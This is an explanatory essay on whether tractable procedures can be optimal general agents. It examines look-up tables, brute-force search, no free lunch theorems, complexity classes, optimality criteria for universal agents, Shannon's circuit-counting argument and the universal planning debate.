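# Look-up tables, brute-force search and the worst-case limits of optimal intelligence

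## The argument and the concepts it uses

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations, chooses actions, and does better or worse by some measure. Most agents have a narrow job, such as playing chess or planning delivery routes. Theorists have also asked how well an agent could do if it had no particular job and had to cope with any surroundings. A common answer is that no procedure that runs in reasonable time and memory can be optimal in general, because such an agent seems to have only two options. It can store the right answer to every situation beforehand, or it can try every possibility until something works. Either way, the time or memory it needs grows exponentially with the size of the situations.

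The argument draws on learning theory, which concerns how many observations an agent needs before it can act well, and computational complexity theory, which concerns how much time and memory a calculation takes once all the facts are known. These two questions are easy to confuse, and confusing them could undermine much of the argument.

Suppose a lock opens to a single code of n bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1) and gives no feedback until the whole code is right. There are 2^n possible codes. Someone with a list of codes can look up the lock's serial number and open the lock on the first attempt, while someone without a list starts at 000…0 and counts upward. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 codes, and trying them all at one per second takes about twelve days. With 40 bits it takes about 35,000 years.

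The list saves time when a code is needed, but it takes up storage and somebody has to compile it. One lock needs only one line. If the serial numbers have m bits, and no rule connects a lock's number with its code, a list for every lock has 2^m lines, and somebody had to find each code before writing it down. Looking up a code is still quick, since each comparison in a sorted list halves the part that remains.

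Structure, meaning any regularity that makes one answer or trial informative about others, can greatly shorten a search or a list. If each wheel of the lock clicks when it reaches its correct position, two settings per wheel are enough, or 2n in all instead of 2^n. If the manufacturer makes every code the serial number read backwards, a one-sentence rule can replace the whole list of codes.

### Agents, policies and implementations

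An environment is whatever receives an agent's actions and returns observations and numerical rewards that measure how well things are going. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Even with only two actions, two observations and a constant reward, a policy has to cover 4^t different histories after t rounds.

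A policy specifies what an agent does but not how the agent works it out. A look-up table implements a policy by storing a separate entry for each input. For the rule "answer 1 if the input contains an odd number of 1s", the table has four entries when inputs are two bits long and 2^n entries when they are n bits long. A short program can implement the same rule by reading the input once and flipping a single stored bit at every 1. So a proof that the table for some policy is enormous does not prove that implementing the policy requires enormous resources.

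Brute-force search tries candidates one after another without using any structure that would rule some out. The candidates might be codes, sequences of moves or whole computer programs. The search takes much more time than looking up an answer in a table, but it needs far less memory because it stores little more than the current candidate.

Ideal theories of rational agency usually assume that both kinds of resource are available. According to *Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of that environment and think through the consequences of every possible course of action. If it is uncertain about the environment, it can consider every possibility at once. An embedded agent, one that is part of the world in which it acts, cannot do any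 of this straightforwardly, partly because a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent.

### Best by what standard?

"Optimal" is defined only relative to a criterion and a set of environments. For example, suppose sixteen locks look identical but each opens to a different 4-bit code. An agent is given one of them and wants to open it in as few attempts as possible.

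Under the most demanding criterion, a policy must achieve the best possible result in every environment of the set, which here means opening each of the sixteen locks on the first attempt. No policy can do this, even with unlimited computing power, because the agent would have to enter 0000 at one lock and 0110 at another without any way to tell them apart.

A worst-case criterion ranks policies by how each performs in the environment where it does worst. Any policy that tries the sixteen codes without repeats needs sixteen attempts at the lock whose code it tries last, so all such policies tie. An average-case criterion ranks policies by their mean performance under some distribution over environments. If all sixteen codes are equally likely, every such policy needs 8.5 attempts on average, so they tie again.

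The average-case and worst-case criteria can rank policies differently when the codes are not equally likely. If half of all owners leave the lock at 0000 and the rest are spread evenly over the other 15 codes, a policy that tries 0000 first needs 5 attempts on average but still 16 in the worst case. Satisficing, which means accepting the first option that meets a set standard, does not require the best option.

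### Growth rates and complexity classes

Complexity theorists measure the resources a computation needs as a function of n, the size of the problem's description. This function is polynomial if it is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, and exponential if n appears in the exponent.

| n | n² | n³ | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion |
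| 80 | 6,400 | 512,000 | about 1.2 × 10^24 |

By the usual convention, a problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it with time and memory that grow at most polynomially with the input size n. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2^n. The convention includes some algorithms that are useless in practice, such as one that takes n^100 steps, but it lets theorists ignore the details of particular machines.

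P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a road map contains a route of under 100 kilometres between two towns.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. An example is whether any setting of the switches in an electrical circuit with n switches and one lamp lights the lamp. A setting that lights the lamp is such a proof, since anyone can check it by tracing it through the circuit diagram, but finding one may be much harder. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question, open since the early 1970s, is whether the two classes are the same.

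A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all of them. The switches-and-lamp problem is NP-hard. NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or common.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it runs. It contains NP, because an algorithm can use brute-force search to test every candidate proof in turn, reusing the same memory each time. A typical problem in PSPACE is to decide whether White can force a win in a game of limited length, meaning that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a further move, and so on until White wins.

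EXPTIME allows exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. It contains PSPACE because a machine with s bits of memory can pass through only about 2^s states before it repeats one and loops forever.

Each class in the series P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME contains the one before it. Theorists have proved only one pair different, P and EXPTIME. The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem of the 1960s, according to which enough extra time always makes some new problems solvable. At least one of the three steps in the series must therefore add new problems, but nobody has proved which. Most complexity theorists think all three do.

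A proof that P differs from NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems, but it would leave open running times between polynomial and exponential, such as n raised to the power log n. The claim that certain NP problems need exponential time is a separate and stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. At present, we can say only that all known algorithms for many NP-hard problems take exponential time.

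### The argument, step by step

Writers tend to mention the argument in passing, as something everybody in the discussion already accepts. In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (November 2018), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to a family of theories of ideal rationality. These theories start with the strategies an agent could actually run and define ideal behaviour by the rule "find the best of these strategies and follow it". Nostalgebraist objected that the rule is usually not itself a strategy any agent could run.

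The piece began as a comment under *Embedded World-Models*, where a reader defended the ideal theories. The reader argued that most problems in the space of all problems amount to turning one string of random bits into another, and that for those no agent can do better than "a brute-force tree-search of all the possibilities". The reader would weight the search towards simpler explanations, though this gains nothing on strings that really are random, because all candidates are equally likely. Another participant noticed that the more general the problem, the more its solution has to look like some kind of brute-force search.

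Neither of them thought this made intelligence hopeless. The reader who wrote about random strings also pointed out that, although no method can compress every file, people compress files every day because photographs and sound recordings are full of structure. The pessimistic conclusion requires further assumptions, and with them the argument runs as follows.

1. A fully general agent is one that we judge on all environments.
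2. To be optimal, it must act as well as possible in each of them.
3. Across all environments there is no common structure for an agent to exploit.
4. Without structure, an agent can only store the answers or try the possibilities exhaustively.
5. Storing the answers and trying everything both cost exponentially much.
6. Therefore no tractable procedure is optimal in general.

The definition of "general" in Premise 1 is a choice, and others may define the word differently. In the lecture *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, Grigoryan (2026) requires only that a general artificial intelligence do well on the problems that agents in the real world face, which are a far smaller and far more regular set.

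Premise 2 is too strong. No agent can meet its criterion in the example of the sixteen identical locks, even with infinite computing power. If "optimal" means best in each environment, no procedure is optimal, so statement 6 is true regardless of tractability. For the argument to be interesting, premise 2 needs a criterion that some policy can meet, such as the best worst-case performance or the best average performance under a stated distribution.

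Premise 3 is supported by the no free lunch theorems, according to which all learning methods do equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight. Under this premise, no regularity is shared by *all* environments, though any one of them may have plenty. For example, the set of all environments includes the lock with the clicking wheels and the lock whose code is its serial number backwards.

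Premise 4 offers two options, memory and search, but they can be combined in varying proportions. Somebody with a list of only the first half of each code can look up that half and search for the rest. For a 40-bit lock, that takes at most 2^20 attempts, or twelve days instead of 35,000 years, and each entry in the list is half as long. The search time and the list size both still grow exponentially, so combining memory and search doesn't refute the argument. But the word "only" in premise 4 has to cover every such combination, and considering just the two extremes doesn't establish that it does.

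### Query cost and computational cost

Premise 5 refers to cost without specifying which kind. Query cost is the number of trials or observations an agent needs, however little computing it does between them. Computational cost is the time and memory it needs when it already has all the relevant information.

The silent lock is hard only because of the number of queries it requires. Whatever order an agent follows, there is a lock whose code comes last in that order, so the worst case is 2^n attempts. An agent that picks its order at random needs about half as many on average. The proof is short and relies on no conjecture. The agent needs very little computation, since a counter that adds 1 after each failure is enough.

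Now suppose that the agent has the lock's complete wiring diagram, of manageable size, and that the lock may open to several codes or to none. The agent can test codes on paper, and if it finds one that works, it can open the lock with a single query. Finding such a code is the switches-and-lamp problem, which is NP-hard. Brute-force search through the diagram still takes up to 2^n tests, but whether some cleverer method needs only polynomially many steps is the P versus NP question. The figure 2^n is now the running time of one particular method, no longer a limit proved from the agent's lack of information.

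Grigoryan discusses results on both sides of this line. On the side of information is a lower bound that Blumer and colleagues published in 1989. It concerns a learner that sees labelled examples and has to find the rule behind the labels, where the rule comes from some known class. The relevant measure of the class is its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. To reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of examples N that satisfies

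N ≥ Ω(d/ε + (1/ε) log(1/δ)),

where Ω means "at least some constant times". The speed of the learner's computer appears nowhere in the formula. If the class contains every yes-or-no rule on inputs of n bits, then d is 2^n, because such rules can label all 2^n inputs in any way at all, and the number of examples has to grow exponentially. If the learner knows beforehand that the answer simply copies one of the n bits, d is at most log₂ n. For 20-bit inputs that is the difference between a dimension of over a million and a dimension of at most 4.

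Grigoryan places computational irreducibility on the computing side. This is Stephen Wolfram's thesis that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to run them step by step, or do something equally slow. The standard illustration is Rule 30, which starts from a row of black and white cells and produces each new row from the last. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. An observer who knows the rule and the starting row has all the information that determines the pattern, yet the pattern looks random and nobody has found a general shortcut for predicting it.

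An irreducible process can still be tractable. Computing t rows from a single black cell takes on the order of t² cell updates, which is polynomial in t and exponential only in the number of digits needed to write t. Wolfram's thesis therefore does not establish premise 5, even for the processes where it holds.

Premise 3 is about the number of queries an agent needs, since it states that an agent learns nothing about some environments from what it has seen in others. Statement 6 is about computation, since "tractable" refers to time and memory. The silent lock shows the gap between them. The counter is already optimal there, both in the worst case and on average over equally likely codes. Opening the lock takes every agent exponentially long, and a much more powerful computer would not save a single attempt. Lack of information makes the best attainable result poor without making it hard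 to compute.

Showing that tractable procedures fall short of the optimum requires the other kind of environment, in which the agent has the diagram but still needs more than polynomial time to find the best action. But a diagram of manageable size is a kind of structure, so premise 3 no longer applies and cannot justify the step to exhaustive trial. The argument needs another reason to rule out a polynomial-time method that finds the best action from the diagram. For NP-hard problems, the only available reason is the conjecture that P and NP differ, whereas for EXPTIME-hard problems there is a proof that no such method exists.

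## Why no method wins over all environments

Premises 1 to 3 concern what an agent can learn from its trials, and the relevant theorems hold however fast the agent computes. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best known of these theorems in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns black-box search, where the only information a method can use about a problem is the results of its own trials. A chemist who can only find out how well a mixture works by testing it is in roughly this position.

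Formally, there is a finite set of points X, a finite set of values Y, and an unknown function f that assigns a value to each point. A method looks at the points it has tried and the values it has found, and then picks a point it has not tried before. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two methods a and b, any number of trials m and any sequence v of m values,

Σ_f P(v | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(v | f, m, b).

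The sum runs over all functions from X to Y, and P(v | f, m, a) is the probability that method a finds exactly the values v, in that order, in its first m trials on f. So if all functions are equally likely, every method has the same probability of finding any given sequence of values, and any score that depends only on those values has the same average for every method. A method that always moves towards higher values is then no better at finding the maximum than one that always moves towards lower values, or one that picks untried points at random.

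### The proof for three points

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, and the aim is to find a point with the value 1. There are 2³ = 8 such functions. Method A tries the points in the order 1, 2, 3, and method B tries them in the order 3, 1, 2.

| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Trial on which A finds a 1 | Trial on which B finds a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
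| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods succeed on the first trial for four functions, on the second for two, and on the third for one, and they never succeed for the remaining function. Every other method has the same totals. Four of the eight functions have a 1 at whichever point the method tries first, two of the other four have a 1 at whichever point it tries next, and one of the last two has a 1 at the remaining point. Adapting to the results doesn't help, because the method sees only zeros until it succeeds.

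A slightly different argument covers every score and all finite sets of points and values. Suppose a deterministic method tries all three points, and we write down the values in the order it finds them. Anyone who knows the method can reconstruct the function from this list, because the method fixes the first point, the first value fixes the second point, and so on. So two different functions never give the same list. There are eight functions and eight possible lists, so each list comes up exactly once. Another method pairs the functions with the lists differently, but the eight lists are the same, and so are the eight scores. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its average is the same too.

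The theorem covers only the number of queries, which Wolpert and Macready count as trials at new points. They exclude methods such as branch and bound, which uses the known objective value of a partial solution to discard many complete solutions without trying them.

*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that the theorem also doesn't cover methods that may repeat earlier trials. At the silent lock with n bits, an agent that guesses at random and forgets its guesses needs 2^n attempts on average, about twice as many as one that counts upward. Remembering past trials therefore helps without any assumption about the code.

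### When the theorem applies

The theorem can also hold for a set of problems that leaves out some functions. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, credit Schumacher and colleagues with the exact condition for a set whose functions are all equally likely. All non-repeating methods tie on every score if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points always gives a function in the set.

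The silent locks from the previous section form such a set. Each lock is a function that equals 1 at its code and 0 everywhere else, and shuffling the values gives a lock with another code. According to *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021), closure defeats search because, even if a searcher knows how many untried points have each value, every arrangement of those values remains equally likely.

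Now suppose that a two-bit lock shows how many bits of each attempt are right. The correct code scores 2, the opposite setting scores 0, and the other two settings score 1. There are four such functions, one for each code, but 12 ways to arrange the scores 0, 1, 1 and 2 over four settings. In the eight missing arrangements, the 0 and the 2 are only one bit apart. An agent can use the fact that these never occur. If 00 scores 0, for example, the code must be 11. Such an agent needs two attempts on average, whereas trying the settings in any fixed order takes 2.5.

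The functions don't all need to be equally likely either. Everitt and colleagues cite a later proof by Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint that two functions need equal probability only if one is a shuffle of the other. In the three-point example, functions with a single 1 could be far more likely than functions with two, as long as the three functions with a single 1 were equally likely.

In the lecture slides *No Free Lunch*, Toussaint (2024) gives a short proof for the case where each value is drawn independently from the same distribution, so one result gives no information about any other. Independence is sufficient for the result but not necessary. At the silent lock, a failed attempt makes every untried code slightly more likely, but by the same amount, so there is still no reason to prefer one.

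Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that sets closed under permutation are very rare. In the three-point example, a closed set that contains one function with a single 1 must contain all three, and the same holds for functions with two 1s. A closed set therefore includes or excludes whole groups of functions, those with zero, one, two or three 1s. These four groups give 2⁴ = 16 closed sets out of 2⁸ = 256, counting the empty set. With five points the share is 2⁶ out of 2³², or one in 67 million, and with ten points it is about one in 10^305.

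This does not show that real problems have exploitable structure, because counting all sets of functions equally is as arbitrary as counting all functions equally. Igel and Toussaint argue separately, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed. One reason is that in many practical problems, points that are neighbours in some sense have similar values, and shuffling the values destroys this pattern.

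An agent can exploit structure only if it knows something about it. Suppose the agent in the three-point example knows that the values never fall from point 1 to point 3. That leaves 000, 001, 011 and 111, and trying point 3 first succeeds at once in three cases out of four, against one in four for point 1. For the other four functions the figures are reversed. An agent that considers the two groups equally likely must allow for all eight functions, and it gains nothing by trying point 3 before point 1. Wolpert and Macready argue more generally that the existence of structure alone does not justify choosing one method over another.

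The theorem also assumes that the sets of points and values are finite. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) credits Maurice Clerc with a proof that the theorem fails for certain classes of continuous functions. Toussaint thinks the main point still holds. If values at points that are not close together are unrelated, a method that avoids returning to the neighbourhood of points it has tried cannot search intelligently.

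### Locks and traps

Everitt and colleagues show that if every function in a closed set has its maximum at exactly k of the |X| points, any non-repeating search method needs (|X| + 1)/(k + 1) trials on average to find one. A silent 40-bit lock with a single code therefore takes an average of about 5.5 × 10¹¹ attempts to open, or about 17,000 years at one per second. If a thousand codes opened it, the average would drop to about 35 years.

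In these search problems, a trial doesn't change the problem, but an agent's actions can change what it faces next. All policies still tie when every environment has equal weight. For example, suppose a deterministic environment lasts two rounds, offers two actions in each, and gives a reward of 0 or 1 that depends on the actions so far. Six rewards define each environment, one for each of the two possible one-action sequences and the four two-action sequences, so there are 2⁶ = 64 environments. Whatever the agent does, the reward it receives in each round is 1 in exactly half of the environments that fit what it has already seen. Every policy therefore earns an average total reward of 1, or T/2 if the environments last T rounds.

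A policy's average score doesn't show how badly it can do in a particular environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which the agent's first move fixes all later rewards, with one action leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. In the mirror image of this environment, the two actions have swapped effects. A policy that picks the action rewarded in the original environment with probability p has an expected reward of p per round there and 1 − p in the mirror image. No policy can therefore guarantee an expected reward of more than ½ per round across both environments, and a policy that doesn't randomise gets nothing in one of them.

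This is a stronger objection to premise 2 than the sixteen locks were. A patient agent eventually opens any of those locks, but here it can only find out which environment it is in by taking an action that permanently determines its outcome, so more time or computing power would not help.

Traps also restrict exhaustive search, one of the options in premise 4, because it works only if the agent can try again after a failure or run its trials in a simulator. If a 40-bit lock destroys its contents after one wrong code, an agent that plans to count upward from 000…0 succeeds with probability 1 in 1.1 trillion, the same as guessing. An accurate simulator would make exhaustive search possible, but anyone who has one already knows how the environment works. Under total ignorance, the agent could at best simulate every environment that fits its history so far. With equal weights, these would favour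 each action equally often, so exhaustive search would be no better than guessing.

### Optimality over all environments

Since no policy can be best in every environment, theorists have proposed weaker criteria. The table shows which policies meet them when the set contains every computable environment, meaning every environment that some computer program could simulate. No probability distribution gives equal weight to infinitely many environments, so the row for the uniform average covers only deterministic environments of a fixed finite length, as in the example with 64 environments.

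| Criterion | What a policy must achieve | Which policies qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | The highest reward in its worst environment | All |
| Uniform average | The highest mean reward with equal weights | All |
| Pareto | No other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | All |
| Strong asymptotic | The shortfall from the best possible value vanishes in every environment | None, for any computable way of discounting future rewards |
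| Weak asymptotic | The shortfall, averaged over time, vanishes in every environment | No deterministic computable policy |

Minimax ranks policies by their worst-case reward. One of the computable environments gives no reward whatever the agent does. Every policy gets zero there and cannot do worse anywhere else, so all policies tie. In a finite search where trials can be repeated, all orders that never repeat a trial also tie, as they did for the sixteen locks. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, quotes the alignment researcher David Dalrymple as saying that worst-case problems are in this sense too easy, because brute-force search already satisfies the criterion.

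Methods can still differ in more detailed worst-case comparisons. Wolpert and Macready note that one method could beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it by small margins on many, with equal averages. Their later paper, *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, describes differences that persist even in the average over all problems. In its setting, a player explores moves and replies in training and then has to choose a move against an opponent who will find the most damaging reply. Suppose the player has tested every reply to move A and knows that A guarantees at least 5 points. If a single reply to move B leaves the player with 2 points, the player has no reason to test more replies to B. A player who tests other moves instead does better on average than one who keeps testing B. The original theorem doesn't cover this case, because the final score depends on replies that the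 player may never have tried.

Pareto optimality excludes only policies that another policy beats in some environment without doing worse in any. Leike and Hutter proved that it excludes none. If another policy beats a policy π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. We can then construct an environment that reproduces this history and gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, so π remains Pareto optimal. This environment is computable even if π is not, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. A policy that always repeats the same action is therefore Pareto optimal.

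Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether an agent that discounts future rewards could at least learn to act optimally in the long run in every deterministic computable environment. The agent's shortfall in each round is the difference between the best value still attainable from that point and the value of its own policy. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this shortfall to shrink to zero in every such environment. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall over all rounds so far shrink to zero in each of them, so the agent may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

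No policy can meet the strong criterion in every environment, because meeting it requires the agent to stop exploring. Suppose "up" always pays ½ and "down" always pays 0. To be optimal in the limit, the agent must eventually give up long runs of "down". But in another environment, which looks the same to this agent, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 in every later round. The agent never finds this out, so its value stays at ½, while always choosing "down" would give a value of at least ¾.

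The weak criterion fails for computable policies because, given a program for a deterministic policy, one can write an environment that runs the program to predict the agent's next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy gets no reward, while the best possible policy gets 1 in every round.

Whether any policy can meet the weak criterion, if it need not be computable, depends on how far ahead the agent looks. When each round's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous round's, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that meets the criterion by exploring at random in longer and longer bursts. When round k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent's horizon keeps growing and no policy meets the criterion. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could meet it, though they think this unlikely.

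They do not think this rules out general AI. The environment in the trick has to be about as complex as the agent and must work against that agent specifically, and most of the world does not seem to be like that. They also point to large classes of environments where their policy works and a computer with a source of random numbers could run it.

Both asymptotic criteria also have a serious gap. An agent that falls into an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from then on and its shortfall is therefore zero. Leike and Hutter add that meeting even the weak criterion requires excessive exploration, including actions that the agent itself expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

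These results undermine statement 6, that no tractable procedure is optimal in general. The statement is false under the first three criteria, since even a policy that always takes the same action is optimal under them. It is true for deterministic policies under the asymptotic criteria, but not because of exponential resource requirements, since a deterministic program fails even with unlimited time and memory for each decision. Premises 1 and 2 would support the argument only if the set of environments were smaller or the environments were weighted unequally.

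### Chollet and Yudkowsky on general intelligence

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet used the no free lunch theorem against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. He argued that because no problem-solving algorithm beats random choice over all possible problems, intelligence is always specialised for some range of problems, in humans as well as machines.

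Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, replied that our universe is not a random draw from the set of all possible problems. It follows regular laws, so what an agent learns in one place is often useful in another.

*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* contrasts tasks such as inventing a technology or carrying out a plan with a function whose values somebody has chosen by rolling a die for each input. Seeing some of that function's values doesn't help you predict the next one. The piece describes an AI that produces original scientific papers every few minutes in every field, and notes that this would not contradict the theorem. The AI would do worse than other methods in worlds made of die rolls, where nobody would need its help.

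Toussaint partly agrees with Chollet. He says artificial general intelligence is impossible if "general" means making no assumptions. He asks researchers to state their assumptions, and suggests some that suit our physical universe, such as that things interact locally and that neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be alike.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that the theorem does not rule out a machine that outperforms humans at every task people care about. Such a machine could be called "specialised for our universe", but that would hardly limit what it could do here. The reply does not show that a single efficient algorithm can exploit all the regularities that matter, or how far ahead of humans such an algorithm would be. Those questions depend on which regularities exist and how much computation it takes to use them, and the theorem covers neither.

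### A prior that favours simplicity

One way to assume regularity without choosing a particular kind is to treat simple functions as more likely than complicated ones. Everitt and colleagues studied this using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(f | X, Y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the function f when given the sets X and Y. The universal distribution assigns f the probability

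P(f) = c · 2^(−K(f | X, Y)),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra bit of program halves the probability. Up to a constant factor, this is also the chance of getting f by feeding a computer a program made of random coin flips, so it suits somebody who believes that an unknown program generated the function.

Under this distribution there is a free lunch once the set of points is large enough. For example, a silent n-bit lock that opens to 000…0 has a description whose length does not grow with n. But there are 2^n possible silent n-bit locks and too few short programs to describe them all, so at least one lock needs a program of n − 1 bits or more. For large n, these two locks have very different probabilities even though one is a shuffle of the other, which violates the condition for a tie. An agent therefore does better on average by trying simple codes first.

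The advantage is limited, however. Everitt and colleagues proved that for every method, computable or not, the expected number of trials is at least a fixed constant times |X|, which is still exponential in n for n-bit inputs. This is because a silent lock is simple to describe but hard to open. Describing one takes a fixed number of bits plus about n more for the code, whereas a typical yes-or-no function on n-bit inputs takes about 2^n bits. The silent locks together therefore keep at least a fixed share of the total probability however large n becomes, and searching among them can be as slow as under equal weighting.

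The constant in the bound may be tiny. For computable methods, a separate proof uses the method's own program to compute a function on which the method does as badly as possible. If the program is 100 bits long, the constant is of the order of 2^(−100). For a 40-bit lock, the bound is then far less than one trial, which makes it useless. It reaches about a trillion trials only for a 140-bit lock. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into their negative results. The results describe how the number of trials grows as problems get larger, and some methods could still be much better than others at any realistic size.

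A simplicity prior helps more with prediction than with search. A predictor sees the next value whatever it guessed, whereas a searcher has to choose between points that would be informative and points that look promising. Everitt and colleagues conclude that simplicity alone does not determine how hard a function is to search, but leave open what other property would.

Agents that act face a further problem because simplicity depends on the programming language. In sequence prediction, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter showed that it can completely change the behaviour of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a simplicity prior. They choose a language in which one of the simplest environments gives zero reward forever after any departure from some arbitrary policy. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects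 more than a negligible reward from doing so, and therefore never discovers that departing from it would not have this penalty. In a suitable language, even doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the optimum. Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

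## How large a look-up table has to be

Premises 4 and 5 are about what an agent has to store or compute, and storing is the simpler case. A table can represent any policy for finitely many histories by listing each history with the policy's action next to it. An agent that follows the table makes the same choices as the original agent, however complicated the original's reasoning was.

Suppose an agent receives one bit per second and never acts at random. Its policy and observations determine its actions, so its possible histories differ only in their observations, and there are 2^t of them after t seconds. A table for histories of exactly one minute needs 2^60 entries, or about 1.15 × 10^18, which take up 144 million gigabytes if each action is a single bit. Every further second doubles the number of entries, and after 4 minutes and 26 seconds it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable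 universe, about 10^80. An agent with a camera needs a far larger table, since a single picture with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can take 256^1,000,000 forms.

An agent with a short memory needs a smaller table. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, consider agents that respond only to the last k steps. If a step can take n forms, the table has on the order of n^k entries. With 10 states and 4 actions, n is 40, so a memory of three steps needs about 64,000 entries and a memory of ten steps about 10^16. But some tasks require a memory longer than k steps, and no table of this kind succeeds at them.

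### Most functions have no small circuit

A short program can sometimes replace an enormous table, as the rule about odd numbers of 1s does. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1949 that this is rarely possible. He studied networks of electrical switches, but the argument is easier to follow with logic gates, which each take two bits and return one.

A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to every n-bit input. It could represent the policy of an agent with n yes-or-no sensors and two actions. Its look-up table has 2^n entries, and each entry can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions.

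Now count the circuits with g gates. A gate must give an output for each of four input combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of gate. Each of its two inputs comes from one of the n sensors or one of the g gates, which leaves g + n choices. One more choice fixes which wire carries the answer. The number of circuits is therefore at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1).

Each circuit computes one function, so if there are fewer circuits than functions, some functions have no circuit of that size.

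For n = 20, a table has 1,048,576 bits, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions. The formula allows about 2^1,012,000 circuits with 30,000 gates. Even if all of them computed different functions, they would cover fewer than one function in 2^36,000. The formula counts each circuit many times, because renumbering the gates or swapping a gate's inputs changes the description but not the circuit. After correcting for this, the same comparison shows that almost all functions of 20 bits need more than 52,000 gates. In general, almost all functions need about 2^n/n gates. Oleg Lupanov showed in 1958 that, for large n, roughly this many gates are enough for any function.

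A full description of the 52,000-gate circuit is about as long as the million-bit table, because it takes about 20 bits to specify each gate. Most functions are like random files, which no method can compress by much.

Shannon's argument doesn't identify any particular function that needs a large circuit. Tossing a coin for each of the million entries would almost certainly produce one, but describing it to somebody else would take roughly a million bits. The odd-number rule needs only 19 gates for 20 bits. By 2022, the best lower bounds that complexity theorists had proved for functions in NP were only slightly above 3n gates, where n is the number of input bits.

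The count also doesn't show that *optimal* policies are large. Over all silent locks, no agent can do better than counting upward, and a counter needs only a few gates per bit. Shannon's result would support premise 5 only with an additional argument that the best policy resembles a randomly chosen one.

### The universal planning dispute

In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots in unpredictable surroundings should carry a "universal plan", which gives an immediate action for every possible situation. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. After each disturbance, the robot can look up what to do next instead of making a new plan.

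Two years later, Ginsberg used a version of Shannon's count against this idea in *Universal Planning*, an article in *AI Magazine*. Sensors that give n independent yes-or-no readings can distinguish 2^n situations, and he concluded that we should expect a universal plan to need on the order of 2^n gates. For a fixed number of actions, the count actually gives 2^n/n, which is still exponential. He added that an approximate plan would not generally help, because the same count applies even to a circuit that decides only whether the robot should act at all.

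Ginsberg's test case was a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nils Nilsson had already written a universal plan for this task, but he gave the robot special sensors that detected how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to free another. Ginsberg objected that any plan becomes small with suitable sensors. In the extreme case, a sensor could report "take action 1 now", and all the difficulty would lie in building the sensor.

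The count was also a potential problem for Ginsberg's preferred alternative, an agent that plans as it goes along, because a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. He answered that people solve planning problems by working out what to do, so a machine might too. He admitted that this depends on the environment behaving predictably.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same regularity can make a policy small without any planning. The count covers arbitrary functions, and the same argument would "prove" that vision is impossible because the work grows exponentially with the number of pixels. He described Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem by copying any stack of lettered blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! ≈ 10^56 ways.

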